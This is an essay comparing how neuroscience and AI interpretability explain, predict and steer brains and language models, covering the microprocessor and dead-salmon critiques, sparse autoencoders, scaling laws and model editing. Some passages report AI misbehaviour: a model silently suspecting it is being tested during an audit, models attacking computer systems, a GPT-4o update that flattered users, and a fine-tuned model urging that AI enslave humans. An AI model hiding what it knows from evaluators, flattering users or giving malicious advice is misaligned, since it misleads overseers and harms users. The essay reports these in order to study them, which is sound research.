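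The example matters because asking a model how it works is the easiest way to study it. Someone who accepted the answer would have thought she understood the model's addition in the algorithm sense, but been wrong about nearly every step. This single case shows that researchers have to check models' accounts of themselves against the activations, though not that those accounts are always false.

### Research aims in late 2026

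A year and a half after the Haiku study, two of the best-known teams in the field had stopped treating full explanation as their main goal. The Google DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress by whether a method helps to solve them. Nanda said that pursuing near-complete understanding had not helped in an important safety test of a Claude model, while a very simple method had worked.

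In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious failures. They still count complete mechanistic understanding as one of six directions researchers are pursuing.

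In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey, who led the Haiku study, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their text may miss problems. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly, including attacks on real computer systems.

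Translating activations into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt vector close to the original, which is difficult if the description leaves out something important. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with ordinary language in place of the list of features.

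In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. These checks were worthwhile because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require a description to be true or even readable. In principle, two copies of a model could come to share a code in which words don't have their usual meanings.

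Anthropic also uses a faster tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. This produces one grid of numbers per layer, which a researcher can apply to new activations with a single multiplication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the tool by grouping similar activations, making a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

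Anthropic already monitors its models with systems based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools contribute to understanding in the algorithm sense, but a statement that a model suspects it is being tested describes only a representation, not the steps. It does not specify which words in the prompt raised the suspicion, which heads and units combined them, or how the suspicion changed the model's answer.

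## Whether the methods of both fields find true explanations

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use similar methods. They remove parts, look for what makes a unit respond, and reduce thousands of recordings to a few patterns. Nobody can check the results against a known correct explanation of a brain or a commercial language model. Researchers can instead test a method on a machine that engineers already understand, or on an untrained network.

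### From a radio to a microprocessor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) retells his joke about how biologists would try. They would get many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged components went with which faults. They would learn, for example, that a radio falls silent without its power lead, but not how it turns a signal into music.

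A radio is far simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two numbers), stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead a researcher towards this explanation.

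Jonas and Kording already had the equivalent of a connectome for the chip. The Visual6502 team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, producing a map accurate enough for a simulated chip to run real games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

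### Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped only one game in about half of the other 385 cases and two games in the rest. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong were "Donkey Kong transistors".

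That would be a mistake, because the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's code, not in the chip. The chip does the same few simple operations for every game. Suppose the damage stops its adder from carrying. The adder still gets 1 + 2 right, because 01 + 10 = 11 in binary involves no carry, but for 1 + 1 it gives 00 instead of 10. If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs this carry before its first picture, only *Donkey Kong* will fail to reach that picture. The other games would go wrong later, when they needed the same carry.

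Some of the 1,565 transistors that made no difference may still matter for instructions that none of the three games uses while starting up.

Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have worked better if they had controlled the code the chip was running. If a program only added numbers, damage that made its sums wrong would suggest that the damaged part belonged to the adder. Neuroscientists have trouble isolating one function this way, because even a simple task requires an animal to see, attend and move.

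### Tuning, wiring and rhythms

Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse, and compared how often it switched with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched much more often at certain brightness levels, much as cells in the visual cortex respond most to certain angles. But they knew that the transistors they picked out as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspect that the games went through stages that differed in both brightness and transistor activity.

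Analyzing the wiring gave better results. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types according to their connections. One type stored values, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and vice versa, and another controlled the registers, which are small stores that each hold one number. These roles are real, although all the transistors are physically the same. But a list of roles does not show that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

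Averaging the activity over patches of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner does, produced rhythms that differed from patch to patch and looked a lot like those in brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and are little help in working out how information flows.

Jonas and Kording then tried Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to work out which brain regions influence which others. It compares two ways of predicting a region's activity Y, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another region, X:

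Yₜ = Σ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ
Yₜ = Σ cₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + uₜ

If the errors u are clearly smaller than the errors e, researchers say that X "Granger-causes" Y. The method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its calculations. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher who didn't already know the chip could not have told which findings were right.

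Finally, they looked for a few patterns that would summarize the activity of all 3,510 transistors:

X ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H

X is the table of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. W gives each transistor's share in six patterns, and H gives the strength of each pattern over time. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, so the method had found variables that the chip uses. But Jonas and Kording could compare the patterns with a list of 25 known signals, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. Even with the list, Jonas and Kording learned little about how the chip processes information.

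### How much the chip result shows

The chip has a complete explanation, so the methods' failure to find it doesn't show that brains or language models are impossible to explain. The methods failed even with perfect recordings and a perfect wiring map, so more data would not have been enough. The experiment also casts doubt on some specific inferences, such as that a part is *for* a behaviour because the behaviour stops without it, or that a unit represents brightness because its activity varies with brightness.

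The chip is an unfair test in one respect. It is general-purpose and runs whatever code it receives, so it could not have contained a part for *Donkey Kong*. Brains and trained networks store what they have learned in their own connections, so they can have specialized parts, such as the compass neurons of the fly. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalizing from processors to brains. But they see little reason to think the methods would work better on brains, and I think the people who use the methods should have to show that they do.

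They also call their own use of the methods naive. They applied each one without a theory of what the chip might be doing, and they say they could have searched for an adder if they had known that chips contain them. Having a theory first also helped researchers explain the fly's compass.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A method can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared related to the task.

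The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Suppose a scan covers 50,000 small volumes of tissue, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test through random noise. About 50 will pass, even in a dead fish. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 5 per cent by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each volume to one in a million.

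*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same warning to AI. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. One common method, probing, trains a simple classifier to read some fact from a network's activations. The paper reports an experiment with the language model BERT, in which probes tried to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the trained BERT with 100 copies that had random weights, no layer of the trained one was reliably better. They measured this with

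p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

so a trained network that beat all 100 would have p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

Random networks do well because they preserve information from their input. "Awful" and "wonderful" have different vectors, and these usually stay different after passing through random weights, so a probe can still learn to separate them. The result therefore shows that this kind of probe can't distinguish what BERT computes from what was already in the words, not that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

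Some findings hold up under this comparison. In a test of whether activations reveal a word's part of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The vectors for the place names already contained much of this information before the first layer, but by the last layers the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions with random layers.

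### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features people can name, face the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many cases, especially with larger models, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

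The features were different in kind, however. Most of those from the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but in the random networks it did not. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for descriptions is not enough to show that a method has found what a model learned. They do not conclude that all such features are artefacts.

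Another test uses data whose true features are known in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, and tested four types of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the others almost none.

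An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong features because different sets of directions can combine to give the same activations, just as someone can reach the same point on a map by going some distance east and then north, or some distance north-east and then north-west. The penalty for using many features is supposed to favour the right directions, but in this experiment it often failed to.

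Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models after fixing some of the autoencoders' parts at random values, or letting the feature directions move only about 37 degrees from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An autoencoder that can move its directions by 37 degrees still learns something, so the comparison is not with pure noise. But it does almost as well on the standard scores as one free to learn any features.

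If these features were a model's real building blocks, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared in both autoencoders. With about 33,000 features on a smaller model, 42 per cent did, and across nine training runs about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. An older autoencoder design gave more stable results. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

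### Several circuits for one behaviour

The two networks for the hallway light used different algorithms for the same task, but even a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Some of these networks computed XOR, the hallway light's function. The researchers found many circuits within one network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several ways to interpret each circuit. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one matched the same network perfectly, even when they tested the match by swapping internal values.

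A simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this can happen. It amounts to a doorbell with two wires, A and B, either of which can carry the signal from the button to the bell. A researcher who removes wire B finds that the bell still works, so wire A alone looks like a complete circuit. So does wire B. A rule that prefers the smallest circuit can't choose between them, because each has one wire. But the researcher can choose by sending current through each wire without pressing the button:

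| Test, with the button not pressed | Real bell | Predicted by "A only" | Predicted by "B only" | Predicted by "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current in either wire | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Current in A | Rings | Rings | Silent | Rings |
| Current in B | Rings | Silent | Rings | Rings |

Only the circuit with both wires gets every case right, so more experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which experiments would distinguish the candidates, especially if the backup pathways operate only in certain contexts.

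Similar problems occur in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits strongly non-unique if two of them reproduce the same behaviour but share few connections. If each has 100 connections and they share 20, the overlap is 20 of 180 distinct connections, or 11 per cent. Changing the wording of a task can also change the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task worked on all the other versions in fewer than half of the cases it tested. These findings make it harder to speak of a single circuit for a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no principled way to predict which wordings will use the same circuit.

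Circuits can also fail in the same way as Donkey Kong transistors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checked whether a circuit's parts recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them damages that task more than others. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, recurred reliably, but removing them damaged other tasks just as much. Removing circuits made of single units mostly damaged their own task, but few of the units recurred from one example to the next. Both kinds passed the usual test of whether the model needs them.

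Biologists have long known that different structures can do the same job, as in the crab's stomach rhythm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws a parallel with language models and cites evidence that one model handles subject-verb agreement in much the same way in English and Spanish. Some findings also hold across models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) followed attention heads that attend to the previous token in models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts. These heads nearly always appeared after about 1,000 training steps, although their positions varied.

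Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. I think that depends on what the explanation is for. Either single-wire circuit is enough to predict when the doorbell will ring, but if someone cuts wire A to silence the bell, it will still ring.

### Better tests

Many of these problems have practical remedies. Comparing a trained network with random ones takes little computation, and 20 random networks are enough for a result below the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Researchers can also report how much an explanation changes with different examples or starting values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under certain changes to the examples.

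Causal tests are harder to pass than probes. In the Dallas experiment, swapping features changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. An untrained network could not pass this test, because it can't name a capital. But a successful intervention doesn't prove that the researchers have found the right parts. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests of editing, the restricted autoencoders did as well as the fully trained ones (0.73 and 0.72). Some methods for matching an algorithm to a network are also flexible enough to find a match in a random network.

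Predicting new cases is a good check on any method. A second scan of the dead salmon would probably have picked out different places, whereas the fly simulation correctly identified most of the neuron types that trigger feeding in real flies. But accurate predictions may not show what the mechanism is. Neuroscientists often support a model of a brain area by showing that it reproduces recordings from that area, but *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found that how well a model matches recordings reveals only a limited amount about the system's architecture.

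Jonas and Kording want neuroscientists to practise on processors, where they can check the answer. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay prefers artificial networks, which resemble brains more closely. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. The chip experiment gives this worry some support, since Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns by hand, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results.

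When the right answer isn't known, Lindsay judges a tool by what its results lead to. The worst result is one nobody can interpret. A somewhat better one offers a vague intuition, and a better one still suggests a specific new experiment. The best outcome is that researchers do the experiment and it confirms the idea. For example, an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to smudges on the image. If the analysis is right, removing the smudge-related activity should make the network more accurate. Researchers can run this test on a network, but they can rarely do anything similar with an animal.

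Lindsay developed the proposal with David Bau, a computer scientist. In the abstract quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, they say that such tests matter most for what they would reveal about the tools themselves. Lindsay has also suggested merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most.

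Interpretability researchers are moving in a similar direction. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and cite calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Lindsay adds that researchers should choose their tools and networks in advance and report every result. Otherwise a tool that works once in twenty attempts could look reliable, because researchers would publish only the success.

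## Whether people can predict, change and repair each system

Even when researchers can't tell whether an explanation of a brain or a language model is true, they can check whether anyone can predict how the system will behave or repair it when it goes wrong. But as with the chess engine, understanding a system in the prediction or control sense doesn't necessarily mean understanding it in the algorithm sense.

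### Predicting neurons

The most accurate models of the visual cortex are themselves artificial networks. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict the activity of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that were watching videos. They then kept the main part of the network fixed and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. They scored it with a corrected correlation:

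r_norm = r / r_max

Here r is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and r_max is an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach. That is below 1 because a neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same video. If the model's correlation is 0.35 and a perfect model's would be 0.5, the corrected score is 0.7. In the MICrONS mouse, the median corrected score across neurons was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and drifting stripes, although it had trained only on natural videos.

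Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, used far more data, from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. They did not correct for noise, so their correlations look lower. The best correlation was 0.37, when the model received both the video and the activity of some other neurons. When it forecast a second of activity from the previous second alone, the correlation was 0.25. More data kept improving the predictions, but networks with more than 80 million weights did hardly any better than smaller ones.

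Predictions for people are coarser, because they rely on scanners. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model based on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. On its best dataset, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response to films, about twice as high as a typical person's own scan had with that average. The model also reproduced classic findings, such as the response of a particular patch of cortex to faces. But it predicts blood flow in someone who is watching or listening, which is far from predicting what that person will say next.

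### Whether accuracy costs understanding

According to Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, neuroscientists pay for this accuracy with understanding. One of her examples is the decoder, a program that turns activity in the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An early decoder gave each neuron i a preferred direction dᵢ and added up the directions, weighted by the neurons' firing rates rᵢ:

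movement = Σ rᵢdᵢ

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the cursor moves down and somewhat to the left. A scientist can see this without calculating anything, which is de Regt's test of understanding. Researchers used this decoder for nearly three decades, even though it wrongly assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Later, an artificial network moved the cursor faster and more accurately, but its builders could not give a similar description of how firing relates to movement. Chirimuuta thinks the network's equations, even if written out, would have too many terms for anyone to understand intuitively.

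Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that a model can be hard to understand and still help scientists understand the brain. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model just adds two numbers. He understands it perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has a term for each of the five factors. She makes arithmetic mistakes and always leaves one term out, yet she predicts the behaviour better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, even though she understands her model less well.

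Crook and Kästner's example is less convincing than it looks. They count prediction and control among the abilities that make up understanding, so Alice's better predictions partly count as better understanding by definition. They also stipulate that her terms match the real factors, whereas nobody knows whether the parts of a trained network correspond to anything in the brain.

An experiment gives their conclusion better support. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) started with a four-layer network that accounted for 73 per cent of the predictable variation in the activity of neurons from mouse V1, and removed parts as long as it still worked. This left a small two-layer model for each neuron, with 16 filters in the first layer and about 32 in the second. These models accounted for 71 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a classical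 model with one filter per neuron.

The small models were also simple enough to learn from. Some V1 neurons respond to a texture, such as gravel, whichever part of it the mouse sees. In the models, most of this ability appeared at the last step, when the model pools signals from a wider area, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer as on the traditional view. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports something similar for human brain scans, where a readable model achieved 88 per cent of the correlation of a more opaque one. So Chirimuuta's trade-off exists, but in these cases most of the accuracy did not require an opaque model. However, Du and colleagues analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably to the test images.

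Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that artificial networks can be useful to neuroscience, but warn that researchers risk replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. They point out that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions well with a false theory. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a modern experiment with a similar result. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the gravitational forces, its answers implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each subset of the data.

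Serre and Pavlick also discuss Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It sometimes predicts well without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. People don't make decisions that way, so its accuracy in those cases isn't evidence that it has captured how people decide.

### Predicting language models

Developers can forecast one thing about a language model very well, which is its average error in predicting text, or loss. The usual formula is

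L(p, d) = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of weights, d is the amount of training text, and E, A, B, a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. DeepMind estimated in 2022 that a was 0.34, so doubling the number of weights shrinks the second term by about a fifth. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

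These forecasts take some care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same regularity in models with just 4 million weights, but only after carefully tuning the training settings. They saw no pattern when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when developers extrapolate to much larger models.

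A model's predicted loss is a poor guide to what it will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On others it jumped suddenly, got worse, or followed no trend. The pattern could also change with details of the test, such as the number of answer choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes predicting task performance from loss as harder than predicting the loss itself.

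Some of the jumps come from scoring only whole tasks. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability q. It succeeds with probability q¹⁰, which is 3 per cent when q is 0.7, 35 per cent when q is 0.9 and 82 per cent when q is 0.98. The model improves steadily at each token, but someone who looks only at completed tasks sees a sudden new ability. Scoring each token separately removes some of the jumps, but not all.

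Failures are even harder to predict. OpenAI's tests of an update to GPT-4o looked good before its release in April 2025, but the company had to withdraw the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas.

The average performance of language models is far more predictable than that of brains, since neuroscientists have no formula that forecasts how capable a growing brain will be. A language model's internal activity is also easier to determine, but mainly because developers can run the model and read off every activation, which doesn't count as prediction in the sense used here. People's specific mistakes may well be easier to predict than those of language models. An employer can assume that an accountant who does long division correctly also knows that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11, but this assumption comes from experience of other people, not from neuroscience.

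### Changing brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. They had found the effect by accident, when an electrode missed its target and Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had received the current. To repeat the effect, researchers needed only to know roughly where to put the electrode.

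These experiments impressed Pope, but it is easy to read too much into them. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients stimulate their own brains, in work that many people have since condemned as unethical. One patient could choose among several buttons. He most often pressed one that gave him the frustrating feeling that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to try to catch the memory. A researcher who only counted the presses would have concluded that that button was the most pleasant.

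Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is much more useful. In 1987 the surgeon Alim-Louis Benabid was using an electrode to find where to destroy tissue in a patient's thalamus when he found that about 100 pulses a second stopped the tremor. Surgeons now more often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, partly because destroying it had relieved similar symptoms in monkeys. In a trial of 156 patients that Günther Deuschl and colleagues published in 2006, stimulation reduced the severity of movement symptoms, measured without medication, by about 41 per cent in six months. Serious complications were more common with stimulation, at 13 per cent compared with 4 per cent on medication alone.

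For this treatment, a surgeon needs to know the target's position to within a few millimetres, and a doctor has to find a suitable current by trial and error. Neither needs to know why the treatment works, which researchers still dispute. The pulses may silence cells near the electrode, drive the fibres that leave them, or break up an abnormal rhythm. The standard circuit model of the disease helped surgeons choose the target, but destroying part of a neighbouring structure, the globus pallidus, relieves involuntary movements, which the model implies it should make worse.

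Newer brain stimulators adjust the current to the patient's brain activity, and Serre and Pavlick list this among the uses for which accurate prediction matters most. The device has to detect a rhythm that tends to accompany symptoms, but it can work without anyone knowing what the rhythm does.

Speech prostheses also work without an explanation of speech. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. They put 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to say a sentence, a network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and the software then looks for the sentence s with the highest score:

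score(s) = log A(s) + α log B(s)

Here A(s) measures how well sentence s matches the estimated sounds, B(s) is the probability a language model assigns to the sentence, and α sets the balance between them. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 97.5 per cent of words right, at about 32 words a minute.

The team needed to know where the cortex controls speech movements, and to have many examples of brain activity paired with sentences the man was trying to say. They did not need to know how he chose his words, or to settle what motor neurons encode, which Chirimuuta describes as an open question. Some of the accuracy also comes from the language model, which uses patterns in English to correct the output. In 2025 the same group turned the man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice without a language model, and listeners understood a little under 60 per cent of the words.

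### Retraining and steering models

Developers usually change a language model by training it further, which lets them correct a bad habit without knowing which weights produce it or how. Further training can also have effects nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. In about 20 per cent of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code, it also gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

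OpenAI researchers later found that a feature related to villainous characters was involved in this behaviour. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage. The repair was ordinary retraining, so it did not depend on finding the feature.

Steering changes activations and leaves the weights alone. Researchers average a layer's activations over texts that show some quality, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add the resulting vector v to the activations h while the model runs:

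h ← h + αv

In an example from Serre and Pavlick, a model receives the word "good". Adding a vector for "antonym" makes it answer "bad", and adding one for "Spanish" makes it answer "bueno". The number α sets the strength of the added vector, and setting it too high disrupts the model's other behavior. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Claude mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question and even described itself as the bridge.

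Steering looks less impressive next to simply asking. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tried to make two small models from Google include a given concept in their answers. A judge model gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for using the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and combined them as

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scores zero if it fails completely on any one of the three criteria. Prompting averaged about 0.9, the best steering method about 0.54, and sparse autoencoders about 0.17. Later that year, some of the same researchers introduced a steering method that narrowed the gap with prompting. It also worked better than prompting at suppressing a concept when users tried to trick the model into mentioning it, which is one practical reason to prefer steering.

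If understanding means control, language models are much better understood than brains, because developers can edit them exactly and undo the edits, which no doctor can do with a brain. But brains may be ahead on the narrower measure of whether intervening inside the system works better than the alternatives. Brain stimulation helped patients with Parkinson's disease more than medication alone did, while steering a model's internal activity usually had less effect than adding a sentence to the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because it competes with prompting, and verbal instructions are not an effective treatment for tremor.

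Although people have more control over language models than over brains, Barez and colleagues write that people neither understand how neural networks work nor reliably control what they do.

### Editing facts

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in a model's weights, for example so that the model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The memory described earlier, W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, shows how this can work. To replace the value stored for the key k with a new value v*, an editor can compute

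W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ

Since k has length one, W′k = v*, so the memory now returns the new fact. For any other key m, the output changes by (v* − Wk)(kᵀm), which is zero if m is at right angles to k. If kᵀm is 0.2, the output for m changes by a fifth as much as the output for k. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) used a refined version of this formula that reduces such changes to other facts.

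"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" chose where to edit by first locating the fact. It added noise to the vectors for the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important ones were in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, and edits there worked well. An explanation of where the model stored a fact seemed to have led to control over that fact.

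Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) compared the two results fact by fact and found that where a fact seemed to be stored was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work best. After accounting for which layer was edited, the fact's location explained at most about a further 3 per cent of the variation in success. Edits often worked in layers where the locating method found little. An edit could change a model's answer at any layer the information passes through, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact is stored.

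Edits also tend to leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to say that someone has a new brother should also change its answers about that person's parents and other siblings. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that the usual tests gave the model parts of the right answer while it was responding. Without this help, the success rate fell from about 97 per cent to about 39 per cent.

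### Why 9.11 seemed bigger than 9.9

In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, an independent research lab, corrected this error in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had recorded which texts activated each of the model's units most strongly, and had trained another AI to summarize the results in English. They then asked the model which number was bigger and looked at the units that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of these usually responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates or to Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the units for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

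This is better evidence of understanding than most successful edits, because the researchers found a plausible cause of the mistake before they removed it. But they found only an influence on the comparison, and the demonstration didn't show how the model compares two decimals when it does so correctly. Suppressing that influence might also make the model worse at questions about dates, where 9/11 does come later.

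Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. They add that knowing roughly what millions of units respond to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have used many treatments before anyone knew how they worked. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still don't fully understand how these drugs remove consciousness. Doctors began treating psychosis with chlorpromazine in 1952, but researchers didn't show until the 1970s that drugs like it work largely by blocking dopamine receptors.

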